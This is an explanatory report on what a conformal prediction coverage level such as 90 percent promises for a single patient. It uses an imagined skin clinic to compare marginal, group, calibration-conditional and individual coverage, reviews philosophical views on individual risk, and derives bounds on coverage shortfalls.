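# What a marginal or group coverage level means for one individual's prediction

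## What a 90 percent coverage statement promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a margin of error around a predictive model's output. It produces a prediction set, which is a list of labels or a range of values that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses beforehand. This rate is called the coverage level and is often set at 90 percent. The permitted share of misses, here 10 percent, is called the error level and written α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the earliest versions to papers that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues published in 1998 and 1999. Much of the current interest comes from machine learning. The method works on top of any model, including neural networks that are hard to analyze directly, and it assumes very little about the data.

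The coverage level is an average over many cases, but people usually encounter it one case at a time, as when a doctor has one patient and a prediction set labeled "90 percent". This report uses an imagined skin clinic as its example throughout. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example, in which a telehealth doctor looks at photographs of a skin condition. The clinic has a model that takes a photograph of a lesion and returns a probability for benign and a probability for malignant, which add up to 1. The clinic also has a calibration set, the records of 999 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose photographs were not used to train the model.

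### From 999 past cases to a set for a new one

The clinic uses split conformal prediction, the most common variant, which splits the data into one set for training the model and another for calibrating it. The original form, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it has to retrain the model for every candidate answer, which usually takes too much computation. The recipe below, including its score, is the opening example in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

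1. Score each past patient. The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A malignant lesion that the model called malignant with probability 0.85 scores 0.15. If the model had given it only 0.10, the score would be 0.90, so a high score marks a bad mistake.
2. Sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of past cases and the brackets mean "round up". With n = 999 and α = 0.1 this is 1,000 × 0.9, the 900th score. Suppose it comes to 0.62. That number is the threshold.
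4. When a new patient arrives, score both labels for her, each as though it were the true one, and issue every label that scores 0.62 or less.

A label with a score of at most 0.62 has a probability of at least 0.38, so a patient whose lesion gets 0.93 for benign and 0.07 for malignant receives the set {benign}, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 receives {benign, malignant}. A sharper model would produce lower scores on the past cases, which would lower the threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, a label would need a probability of at least 0.70 to be included, and the patient with 0.55 and 0.45 would receive an empty set, which looks odd but is allowed.

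The n + 1 in step 3 counts the new patient along with the old ones. For a clinic with 999 records, the extra 1 makes no difference after rounding. With 100 records, it moves the threshold from the 90th score to the 91st. With eight or fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the threshold is set at infinity by convention and every patient gets both labels.

### Why the ranks give at least 90 percent

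The argument rests on one assumption about the patients, which is that they are exchangeable. This means the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to have come in any order. Formally, let Z₁, …, Z₉₉₉ be the past patients (features and diagnosis together) and Z₁₀₀₀ the new one. The sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. This holds for independent draws from one population, and also for draws without replacement from a finite list, which are not independent. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker assumption than independent draws from one population.

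The proof stops applying to the next patient if she is no longer interchangeable with the 999 calibration patients, which could happen if the clinic buys a new camera or begins to take referrals from a transplant ward where skin cancers are more frequent. Hullman and colleagues point out that the method places no restriction on how the training data relate to the calibration data, so the clinic can use a model trained in another country. But it can't calibrate on the same photographs that trained the model. Models tend to fit their training cases better than new ones, so the scores would be too low, and so would the threshold.

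If the new patient's diagnosis were already known, she could be scored in the same way as the others, making 1,000 scores in total. Setting ties aside, her score would be equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000, because she differs from the others only in having come last, and under exchangeability the order of arrival carries no information.

Her true label enters the set exactly when her score does not exceed the 900th lowest of the 999 old scores. This is equivalent to her score ranking among the lowest 900 of all 1,000. If her rank is 900 or lower, at most 899 old scores lie below hers, so the 900th old score lies above it and her label is included. If her score exceeds the 900th old score, at least 900 old scores lie below hers, so her rank is 901 or higher. The chance of a rank from 1 to 900 is 900 in 1,000, which gives the 90 percent coverage.

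This count does not require knowing the diagnosis in advance, because the staff score both labels and one of them is always the true one. For other sample sizes, the probability is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this probability is exact when no two scores tie. Ties can only raise the coverage. The same count explains the small correction in step 3. With 100 past cases, the 90th score would give 90/101, or 89.1 percent coverage, and the 91st gives 91/101, or 90.1 percent. For this reason, jjcherian suggests in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?* that the conformal step be read modestly, as removing a bias from an estimated threshold.

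The argument does not depend on how good the model is. Suppose the clinic's model ignored the photograph and returned a random number between 0 and 1 as the probability of malignancy. The scores on the past cases would spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 900th would be near 0.90, and every label with a probability of at least 0.10 would go into the set. About 80 percent of patients would then receive both labels. The other 20 percent would receive a single label picked by chance, which would be right for half of them. The sets would therefore contain the correct label for 90 percent of patients, as promised, so a stated coverage of 90 percent is no evidence that the model can tell a melanoma from a mole. Angelopoulos and Bates make the general point that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the sets depends on the score.

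### What the probability averages over

In symbols, with X for a new patient's recorded features, Y for her diagnosis and C(X) for the set she receives, the guarantee reads

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call this marginal coverage, where "marginal" means averaged. The probability P is averaged over which 999 past patients the clinic happens to have on file, which new patient comes in, and what her lesion turns out to be given how it looks. The proof treats the model as fixed.

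Suppose a thousand clinics have copies of the same model. Each draws its own 999 past patients from the same population, computes its own threshold and then sees one new patient. About 900 of the thousand prediction sets will contain the right diagnosis. The actual clinic, however, has one calibration set and will use one threshold for months, on patients who differ in ways its staff can see. The other kinds of coverage average over less, because they fix one or more of the calibration set in use (D), the group of patients (G) and the exact combination of features (x).

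| Kind of coverage | In symbols | Question it answers at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y ∈ C(X)) | How often does this way of making sets succeed, over all the calibration sets and patients that might have turned up? |
| Calibration-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) ∣ D) | How often will sets made with the threshold now in use succeed, over the clinic's future patients? |
| Group | P(Y ∈ C(X) ∣ X ∈ G) | How often do the sets succeed for patients over 70, say? |
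| Individual | P(Y ∈ C(X) ∣ X = x) | How often do they succeed for patients whose recorded features are exactly this patient's? |

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the table's calibration-conditional coverage "training-conditional coverage" and its individual coverage "test-conditional coverage"; many papers call the latter just "conditional coverage." *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) distinguishes eight notions, arranged as the corners of a cube, according to which, if any, of the calibration data, the features and the true label one holds fixed. The table's group and individual rows still average over calibration sets unless one also fixes the calibration data, D.

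When a clinic manager hears "90 percent", she probably has calibration-conditional coverage in mind. This coverage is random, because a different draw of 999 patients would have produced a different threshold. Marginal coverage is its average over all such draws, so the marginal guarantee keeps that average at 90 percent or above, but coverage for a single draw can be lower. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the marginal guarantee because an "unlucky" calibration set may lead to poor coverage for all later patients. The objection is right in principle, but it matters less as the calibration set grows. The typical deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so an unlucky draw would typically reduce coverage much less at a clinic with 999 records than at one with 50.

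More records do not cure uneven coverage between groups. If the groups G₁, …, G_K divide up the patients, then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = Σₖ P(X ∈ Gₖ) · P(Y ∈ C(X) ∣ X ∈ Gₖ).

Marginal coverage is an average of the group coverages weighted by group size, so a small group has little effect on it. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives an invented dermatology example in which 95 percent of patients are white and 5 percent are black, with coverage of 92 percent for white patients and 62 percent for black patients. The overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.62, or 90.5 percent, which still meets the promised 90 percent.

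The same paper also reports results on HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images. The sets met the overall guarantee but covered nevi (ordinary moles) too often and every other class, including melanoma, too seldom. The groups here are diagnoses rather than kinds of patient, so coverage is conditioned on Y, not on X as in the table. A clinic has good reason to care about coverage among melanomas, but a doctor cannot tell whether that figure applies to a particular patient, because the doctor is still trying to make the diagnosis.

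The clinic can get a guarantee for a group defined by features if it names the group in advance and calibrates only on that group's members. The rank argument then applies within the group. If 40 of the 999 past patients were under 25, the threshold for young patients would be the score at rank ⌈41 × 0.9⌉, the 37th of their 40 scores. The prediction sets would cover at least 90 percent of patients under 25, still on average over calibration sets. The drawback is that the threshold would be based on 40 cases instead of 999.

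Individual coverage takes this to its limit, where everyone in the group has the same recorded features. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the gap between marginal and individual coverage with a doctor who tells a patient that, given her age, family history and symptoms, she can expect a drug to lower her blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. At a marginal level of 95 percent, such statements are right for 95 percent of all the patients who might arrive. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95 percent. Individual coverage would rule this out. However, when features vary continuously, as they do in a photograph, no method can guarantee individual coverage for every possible population without making its prediction sets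 uselessly large.

### A set made from one patient's features

The clinic's 90 percent is not about the individual patient. It is easy to misread because her set comes from her own photograph, just as the doctor's sentence in that example begins with the patient's own age, history and symptoms. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that call such sets "personalized". The clinic's numbers can show why the 90 percent does not apply to her in particular.

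Suppose that one patient in twenty has a certain kind of unpigmented lesion that is always malignant, and that the model gives each of these lesions a 0.95 probability of being benign. The true label, malignant, then scores 0.95. Suppose also that every other patient scores below 0.90. Among the 999 past cases, about 50 are of the unpigmented kind, and these have the highest scores. The 900th score in the sorted list falls among the remaining 949 or so, at 0.62 as before. The sets therefore cover nearly 95 percent of the ordinary patients and none of those with an unpigmented lesion, which is about 90 percent of all patients. Exchangeability holds, and every step of the procedure was done correctly. Yet a woman with an unpigmented lesion will receive the set {benign}, made from her own photograph, and that set is wrong for every patient like her.

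Her features affect the prediction set only through the two probabilities that the model returns. The threshold for those probabilities is calculated from other people's data, and the model classifies nearly all of their lesions well. When the model is confident but wrong, the set will be small and leave out the correct label, and the threshold cannot correct for this.

The example is deliberately extreme, but the tendency is real. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score in step 1 gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too seldom and easy ones too often. To even this out, they recommend a score that adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to and including the true one. That may well help a clinic whose model gives its top label a lower probability in the cases it is more likely to get wrong. At this clinic, it would cover the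 woman with the unpigmented lesion only by giving every patient both labels. With two labels, a true label that the model ranks second scores 1 under the new rule, because the two probabilities add up to 1. A 900th score of 0.62 under the old rule means that in at least 100 of the 999 past cases the true label had a probability of 0.38 or less, and so ranked second. The 900th score under the new rule is therefore 1, which is the highest possible score, so every label is included.

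Turning a frequency into a probability for a single case requires choosing which cases to count, and the chosen group is called the reference class. A patient over 70 belongs to many groups, including everyone who comes to the clinic and patients over 70, and these groups can give different figures. The clinic's 90 percent is proved for all patients together, averaged over the possible calibration sets, including those the clinic never drew. The doctor has to work out what that figure entitles her to say about one patient, with one photograph and one prediction set.

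## What the 90 percent can mean for one person

The patient whose lesion the model rated 0.93 benign and 0.07 malignant has the prediction set {benign}, and she asks the doctor whether there is a 90 percent chance that it is right. The doctor knows how the clinic arrived at the 90 percent, but answering her also requires an account of what a chance means for one person, and statisticians and philosophers don't agree on one. Some hold that the 90 percent describes only the procedure. Others read it as a group's frequency applied to the patient, a physical tendency in her, or a degree of belief.

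### The procedure and the set it produced

On the strictest view, the 90 percent stops applying once the clinic has issued the set, because the set {benign} either contains her diagnosis or it doesn't. Jerzy Neyman took this view of confidence intervals, which he introduced in the 1930s. A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample to estimate a fixed unknown quantity, such as the average height of a population. A 95 percent method produces ranges that contain the quantity in 95 percent of samples. Neyman held that the 95 percent doesn't apply to one finished range, because by then neither the range nor the quantity varies.

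A prediction set is much like a confidence interval, but it is about the outcome of a new case rather than a constant. That outcome may still be undecided, as when a model predicts whether someone will have a stroke in the next five years. At the skin clinic this difference disappears, because the lesion is already benign or malignant when the camera takes the picture.

People do put probabilities on settled matters, though. Someone who shuffles a pack and lays the top card face down will say it has a one in four chance of being a heart. A better reason for Neyman's caution is that a finished interval can itself give evidence about whether it contains the true value. Suppose a thermometer gives readings that fall anywhere within half a degree of the true temperature, all equally likely. The range between two readings contains the true temperature when one is too low and the other too high.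 This happens half the time, so the range is a 50 percent confidence interval. If the readings are 0.6 degrees apart, they can't both be on the same side of the true temperature, so the range certainly contains it. If they are 0.01 degrees apart, the range contains it only about one time in a hundred. Although the procedure works half the time, it would be a mistake to give either of these intervals a 50 percent chance of containing the true temperature after seeing the readings.

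A doctor who keeps to the procedural view avoids that mistake, but she has nothing to tell the patient. Some critics of group statistics have tried to calculate a margin of error for the individual, as Hart, Michie and Cooke did in 2007 for scores that predict violence. They illustrated it with a card game in which the player loses on a diamond and wins on any other suit. They calculated that over 10,000 deals he can be 95 percent certain of winning between 74 and 76 percent of the time. For a single deal, their formula gave a range of 12 to 99 percent. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that the success rate on a single deal can only be 0 or 100 percent, so the range is meaningless. An interval should instead express uncertainty about the group's rate, which comes from limited data. At the clinic, that uncertainty comes from having only 999 records, and it doesn't grow when the doctor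 turns to a single patient.

### A frequency borrowed from a group

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. Dawid traces the figure to the website of Myriad Genetics, a testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The US National Cancer Institute later gave a figure of 55 to 65 percent for women with a harmful BRCA1 mutation. Both figures describe groups of people, and they differ because the groups and data differ, not because anything about Jolie changed.

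Strict frequentists, who define probability as frequency, don't apply a group's figure to any one member. In Richard von Mises's 1928 theory, a single event has no probability. Others allow it when the cases are repeated trials under identical conditions, like tosses of one coin, but patients don't meet that condition. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, recalls a warning from Austin Bradford Hill, a pioneer of clinical trials, that a trial shows how a group reacted but perhaps only very rarely allows a doctor to say what will happen to a particular patient.

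The clinic's prediction sets are right for 90 percent of patients overall, but that figure can be badly misleading when applied to one patient. The sets are always wrong for the one patient in twenty with an unpigmented lesion, and they are right more than 90 percent of the time for the other patients.

### A tendency in the patient

Doctors often talk as though each patient had her own risk, which a drug can lower. Fuller takes this way of talking seriously. When a doctor says that a statin, a drug against high cholesterol, lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack, she means that the drug does something to the patient, not that it changes the doctor's opinion. Fuller concludes that medicine treats individual risk as a propensity, a physical tendency of the single case toward an outcome. Karl Popper championed this interpretation of probability, and philosophers often illustrate it with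 a radioactive atom's tendency to decay.

Fuller objects that nobody has established that the mechanisms behind heart attacks, such as a fatty plaque that ruptures and leads to a clot, involve real chance. Even if they do, the average in a population may be a poor estimate for most of its members. When 3 percent of a group have heart attacks, each member might have had a 3 percent tendency to have one, or 3 in 100 might have been certain to have one and the rest certain not to. The study's result would be 3 percent in both cases. Fuller worries that doctors who assume everyone has the same tendency will see everyone as a patient with a risk to treat, and will treat too many people.

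He also argues that such studies don't measure propensities. One can find the propensity of a hundred-sided die by examining its weight and faces. An epidemiologist instead counts outcomes in a population, which is more like counting the colored balls in an urn. The count doesn't show the physical make-up of any particular ball.

The propensity reading fits the skin clinic even less well than it fits heart attacks. The patient's lesion is already either benign or not, so the set {benign} has a propensity of either 0 or 1 to be right. Real chance may affect which patients come to the clinic, but that chance would be a property of how patients arrive, not of her.

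The direction of causation is also a problem. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, a reply to Fuller, describes a difficulty that philosophers call Humphreys's paradox. Monday's weather may tend to produce rain on Tuesday, but Tuesday's rain has no tendency to produce Monday's weather, even though probability theory defines a conditional probability in both directions. Diagnosis from a photograph raises this difficulty because the tumor produces the look of the lesion, while the clinic wants the probability of the tumor given the look.

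Devanesan points to Mauricio Suárez as a modern defender of propensities. Suárez ties each propensity to the specific conditions that generate the outcome and would test it against frequencies in a suitable population. This makes the idea clearer, but someone still has to show that the population shares the patient's conditions.

### A degree of belief, and the evidence behind it

Fuller proposes treating the number as a credence, or degree of belief. He imagines an urn of colored balls in which 3 percent are light gray, representing people who will have a heart attack. If someone draws a ball without looking at it, its color is already fixed, but 3 percent is still the sensible degree of belief that it is light gray. If H is the hypothesis that the patient will have a heart attack and E is the evidence from studies, then P(H ∣ E) equals the frequency in the population. Fuller means the credence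 a doctor ought to have given that evidence, whatever she actually believes.

This suits the clinic, since the lesion's nature is already fixed, like the ball's color. It also makes sense of an average over different kinds of patient, which may be far from one patient's propensity but, as a credence, expresses the doctor's uncertainty about which kind of patient she has. Fuller can also account for treatment. The doctor compares her credence for a treated patient with her credence for an untreated one, and gets the difference between them from trials.

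Fuller states that the proposal assumes the doctor has no independent evidence about the patient. He suggests in a footnote that a doctor who does have such evidence can start from the group's figure and update it.

Devanesan thinks the real difficulty is that a credence can be coherent and still absurd. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, and 1 percent sure that it won't, breaks no rule of probability. Credences therefore have to be based on evidence, and the evidence about a patient usually comes from several groups. She may belong to a population with a 3 percent rate of heart attacks and also have diabetes or be an athlete, and existing studies may not cover people who share everything the doctor knows about her. If a patient takes two drugs, and doctors know the effect of each alone but not how they interact, Devanesan says that no credence would be rational.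 He advises estimating the individual's propensity first, preferably from a causal model, and then matching one's credence to it.

Devanesan seems right on the main point, which is that the clinic's doctor can understand the 90 percent as a credence and still not know whether to adopt it, because she also has a photograph and a medical history. His remedy is harder to accept, because a lesion whose nature is already settled has no interesting propensity left to estimate. The verdict on the two drugs also looks too strong, since a doctor who has to choose a treatment will act on some estimate, and a wide range is better than nothing. The two philosophers are closer than the exchange suggests, since Devanesan agrees that a doctor who knows only the group's frequency should adopt it.

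Philosophers call the choice among groups the reference class problem, and many have treated it as a defect of frequentism. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival interpretations of probability face it as well. A propensity depends on how one describes the set-up, and "a patient at this clinic" and "a patient with an unpigmented lesion" are different set-ups. On the classical view, probability is a share of equally likely possibilities, so it depends on how one divides them. Two coin tosses, for example, have three outcomes if one counts heads and four if the order matters. Subjectivists can avoid the problem by requiring only that beliefs be coherent, but Hájek objects that this leaves unclear why probability should guide anyone. If they also require beliefs to follow frequencies, they must specify which ones.

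Hájek's remedy is to make conditional probability basic, so that every probability is the probability of one thing given another. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define P(A ∣ B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B). At the clinic, the probability that a set is right is 0.90 given that the patient attends the clinic and 0 given that her lesion is unpigmented. These don't conflict, and there is no question about which is the true probability. The doctor still has to decide which to act on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that statistical tools can reduce it across many predictions, but these tools cannot solve it for one individual.

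### From the group to the individual, and back

Dawid has approached the same difficulty both by starting from group frequencies and looking for the individual's probability, and by starting from numbers for individuals and asking how the group's frequencies constrain them. He calls an interpretation of probability "groupist" if it makes probability a property of collections, as frequentists do, and "individualist" if it attaches probability to single events, as propensities and personal credences do.

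Exchangeability, the assumption behind conformal prediction, is the best way to get from the group to the individual. The previous section treated it as a fact about how patients arrive. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who took all probabilities to be personal, treated it as a person's own judgment that the order of the outcomes makes no difference. In 1937 he proved that anyone who judges an endless sequence exchangeable must expect the frequency to settle at some value p, and that if they learned p, it would become their probability for each case.

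Exchangeability requires much less than identical conditions. A teacher may know that her class has both brilliant and weak students and still judge their exam results exchangeable, as long as she can't tell which students are which. Once she learns that one of them, Karl, is especially bright, she can no longer use the class's failure rate as her probability that Karl will fail.

Exchangeability can also give more than one value for the same person's risk. Suppose Karl is about to take a statistics exam and his teacher knows nothing special about him or the exam. She could use either his failure rate in all his other exams or the other students' failure rate in statistics as his risk of failing. Exchangeability justifies both choices, but the two rates will usually differ, and neither uses everything she might know. Dawid concludes that no way of getting from group to individual risk is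 entirely satisfactory.

For the opposite route, Dawid imagines a forecaster who uses any method to give the probability of an event, such as rain, for each case in a long sequence. He requires only that the forecasts be calibrated, meaning that they agree with what happens, and doesn't assume that there are true probabilities to compare them with. He then makes the calibration test stricter in steps.

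1. Over all days, the average forecast should match the share of days on which it rains. A forecaster who always says 50 percent passes wherever it rains half the time, even if wet and dry days strictly alternate.
2. On the days when the forecast is 30 percent, it should rain 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other values. The same forecaster still passes.
3. Forecasts and outcomes should also agree on a subset of days that someone picks without regard to the weather, such as every second day. Where wet and dry days alternate, he now fails.
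4. They should agree on every subset that someone can pick using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

The information base is the information that a forecaster may use. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same base and both pass the last test, their forecasts must grow closer as the sequence continues. The information base and the outcomes together therefore determine the individual probabilities, but only in the long run. A forecaster could change the first thousand forecasts and still pass, so no single person gets a definitive number.

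The right forecasts are also typically impossible to compute. Any forecasting rule can fail, because it could rain on every day when the rule gives less than a 50 percent chance of rain and stay dry on all other days.

The same tests apply to the clinic's "90 percent" if we treat it as a forecast, made for each patient, that her set will contain the diagnosis. If the information base records only that she is a patient of the clinic, the forecast passes, provided that the threshold in use really covers 90 percent. If the base also records whether the lesion is pigmented, the forecast fails, because none of the sets for unpigmented lesions contains the diagnosis. The correct forecasts are then 0 for patients with unpigmented lesions and about 0.948 for the rest. Weighted by group size, their average is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.948, or 0.90. Dawid shows that, in general, the correct forecasts on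 a richer base average out to the correct forecast on a poorer one.

Dawid concludes that an individual risk is always relative to an information base. Someone who believes that the world is fully determined can accept this, since a complete base would give only risks of zero or one, while the bases people actually have give risks in between. He would keep the term "individual risk," but wants anyone who uses it to explain what they mean. He thinks people who have richer information should generally use it, but he also sees a case for deliberately using a short list of facts, because forecasts from very detailed information are harder to get right.

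One of his examples is a 2013 study by Aharoni and colleagues of released offenders who had done a task in a brain scanner. They followed the group for four years and estimated a 52 percent chance of rearrest for those with low activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and 31 percent for those with high activity. Suppose a newly released man has low activity. The study compared groups, so it can't show that his brain gives him a 52 percent tendency to reoffend. The 52 percent is an estimate for someone when all we know is that he resembles the people in the study and had a low reading.

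If the two groups were equally large, the figure for him before the scan would have been 41.5 percent. The scan raises it to 52 without changing anything about him, and his age or criminal record could change it again. The group figures are also doubtful. Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist, reanalyzed the data by testing predictions on people whose data were not used to fit the model, and found that adding brain activity improved accuracy by less than 3 percent. A parole board with no other information could perhaps start from a corrected version of the 52 percent, but parole boards nearly always have more to go on.

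### Burri's case against individual figures in moral rules

In many moral theories, whether a person may impose a risk on others depends on the probability of harm. The philosopher James Lenman, for instance, compares a motorist whose country drive imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on the locals with a man whose kitchen explosions impose a one-in-ten risk on his neighbors. He attributes the moral difference largely to these two probabilities. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that principles about imposing risk should not refer to quantified individual risks.

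Burri's main example is the owner of a Pit Bull who wants to know how much risk his walks impose on other people. He estimates 0.00000137 accidents per hour from accident statistics and a guess at the hours people spend walking dogs. The breed and his crowded neighborhood probably raise the risk in his case, while the leash, the dog's good nature and his own experience probably lower it. He will find no data on most of these factors. Burri claims that a careful reasoner with good statistical training would refuse to put a number on this owner's risk. In that case, a principle that requires the number can't guide him, and it often leaves open whether something as ordinary as walking a dog is permissible.

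She distinguishes this from the reference class problem because a person may know exactly which factors matter and still be unable to measure their effects. When society has defensible rules for an activity, based on society-wide data, she thinks people should follow them except when their circumstances defeat a rule's purpose.

The clinic has the same gap, since its doctor may think that childhood sunburn and the lighting in the photograph both matter but have records of neither. But some of Burri's own concessions count against her conclusion. She accepts that if mountain lions attack 95 percent of the time when someone approaches their cubs, a hiker should heed the figure, even if every lion is either very gentle or almost certain to attack. She also accepts that insurers reasonably rely on averages. Finally, she describes Lisa, an experienced owner who walks a friendly Labrador on a leash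 in the countryside. Everything known about Lisa lowers her risk, so the national average is an upper limit on her risk, which may be enough to show that she complies with a rule.

So a number can guide a decision without fitting the individual exactly. The indeterminacy Burri finds also depends on requiring the figure to reflect every factor a careful reasoner thinks relevant. If a rule listed the facts to use, as Dawid suggests a statute could, the clinic could often estimate the figure from its records. Burri could reply that this would no longer be an individual risk, and in her sense of the term it wouldn't be. Her argument is a good reason not to present a group's figure as one person's own, but a much weaker reason to keep numbers out of the rules, especially for an institution with data and someone to analyze them.

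### When the doctor can adopt the 90 percent

Fuller, Devanesan and Dawid would all let a doctor apply a group's figure to a patient when she knows nothing that distinguishes that patient from the rest of the group. In conformal prediction, the precise form of this condition is exchangeability. The rank argument in the previous section works for any exchangeable probabilities, including a doctor's own degrees of belief. If she judges the 999 past patients and the new one exchangeable, then before she looks at any scores, she must be at least 90 percent confident that the set will contain the diagnosis.

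The doctor then looks at the calibration records and at the patient. She can still use the 90 percent for this patient only if nothing she found in the records makes her expect noticeably better or worse coverage from the threshold in use, and she knows nothing about the patient that bears on whether the set is right. Every patient differs from the others in some way, such as her address. A difference matters if the doctor would expect a higher or lower share of correct sets among patients who have it.

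A doctor can be 90 percent confident in one patient's set without believing that coverage is the same for every patient. She may know that the model fails on a group that makes up one patient in twenty, but 90 percent remains reasonable as long as she can't tell whether this patient belongs to it. The clinic's receptionist, who knows only that the patient has received a set, could fairly stake nine dollars to win one that the set is right. The same bet would not be fair for a doctor who has seen that the lesion is unpigmented and knows how the model does on such lesions. If she has never heard of the model's trouble with them, her 90 percent may be as reasonable as the receptionist's, even though the set is certainly wrong. Her ignorance is harder to excuse if the clinic's own 999 records would have shown her the problem.

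For the patient who asked, the doctor has a photograph, a probability of 0.93 and a set with one label. She can answer "90 percent" only if she has no reason to think that sets contain the correct label more or less often than that for patients who share those features.

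## Working out how far coverage can fall below the stated level

If the skin clinic's doctor has reason to expect fewer correct sets for patients like hers, she needs to know how far below 90 percent their coverage could be. The clinic may have drawn an unlucky calibration set, which lowers coverage for its patients as a whole, or the sets may cover her kind of patient badly. She can calculate a limit on the first shortfall from the coverage level and the number of past cases in the calibration set, and a limit on the second from the coverage level and that group's share of all patients.

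### An unlucky calibration set

Suppose the clinic had 10 past cases instead of 999. The threshold would be the score at rank ⌈11 × 0.9⌉, the 10th, which is the highest of the ten. Its true coverage is the share of everyone who might ever come to the clinic who would score no higher than the threshold. That share is below 85 percent only if all ten past patients came from the lowest-scoring 85 percent, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7 percent. About one in five clinics with ten records would therefore have a "90 percent" threshold that covers fewer than 85 percent of their patients.

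The same reasoning works for any number of records n and any rank k. Coverage falls below a value c when at least k of the n past patients come from the lowest share c of the line. The probability of this is the same as that of getting at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability c, which a spreadsheet can calculate. Coverage given the calibration set therefore follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, a probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage that the rank argument gave in the first section.

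| Past cases | Rank of the threshold | Average coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 85% | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 20% | 74% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 11% | 83% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 86% |
| 999 | 900 | 90.0% | under 0.001% | 88% |

These figures assume that scores vary continuously, so no two tie, and that the patients are drawn independently from one population. Exchangeability alone would not be enough. If the clinic's 999 records were photographs of only 300 people, coverage would probably vary more than the table shows.

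In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Klaus-Rudolf Kladny and colleagues tested this with a model trained on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue to sort them into nine tissue types. They calibrated the model on many separate small sets of images. With 10 images per set, 19 percent of the sets gave coverage below 85 percent, although the average over all sets stayed above 90 percent. They report that the shortfall disappeared at 200 images, where the formula gives 1.5 percent. The close match at 10 images is expected because the formula doesn't depend on the model or the images, so any classifier with continuous scores would have given about the same result.

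Kladny and colleagues recommend a guarantee about the calibration set in use, which Vovk derived in 2012. It allows for a shortfall ε and a small probability δ of an even worse one:

P( coverage given the calibration set ≥ 1 − α − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the chance of at most ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ − 1 misses among n cases when each case has a chance α + ε of being a miss. The brackets mean "round down". For the clinic's 999 cases, the limit is 99 misses. If each case had an 11.6 percent chance of being a miss, the chance of 99 or fewer would be 5 percent. The clinic can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that its threshold covers at least 88.4 percent of future patients. As with Neyman's confidence intervals, the 95 percent describes the procedure of drawing calibration sets. To have the same confidence in a full 90 percent, the clinic could move its threshold from the 900th score to about the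 915th, which would make its prediction sets slightly larger.

According to the paper, this guarantee becomes useful only with very large calibration sets, which are hard to collect in medicine. The guarantee is clearly too weak to be useful with 10 or 50 records. With 999, however, the guaranteed coverage is only 1.6 percentage points below the stated level, so "very large" seems to mean between several hundred and a thousand cases. Many clinics could collect that many for a common complaint.

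In *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi (2025) shows that coverage typically differs from its target by about √(α(1 − α)/n). At a 90 percent level (α = 0.1), this is 3 percentage points for n = 100 records and just under 1 point for 999. He adds that nobody could even estimate a predictor's coverage more accurately than this from the same number of cases. These results apply to split conformal prediction, but full conformal methods offer no such guarantee without further assumptions.

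### What a group's size guarantees

A larger calibration set does nothing for a patient whose kind of lesion the model misjudges. The limit here comes from counting misses. If the sets miss 10 percent of all patients, then the misses within any one group can't come to more than 10 percent of all patients. For a group that makes up a share w of the patients, the miss rate inside the group is therefore at most α/w, and

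group coverage ≥ 1 − α/w.

At a 90 percent level, a group that makes up half of the patients has at least 80 percent coverage, and a group that makes up a fifth has at least 50 percent. A group that makes up a tenth or less has no guarantee. The worst case is when every miss falls inside the group. The clinic's unpigmented lesions come close to this, although the sets also miss some of the other patients.

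The bound holds for diagnoses as well as for kinds of patient. Suppose that 8 percent of the clinic's lesions are malignant and that its model gives every photograph a 0.95 probability of being benign. The 920 or so benign cases on file all score 0.05, so the 900th score is 0.05 and every patient receives the set {benign}. Coverage is 92 percent, above the promised 90 percent, yet the clinic misses every cancer. A real model would do better, but we can't tell that from the 90 percent figure alone.

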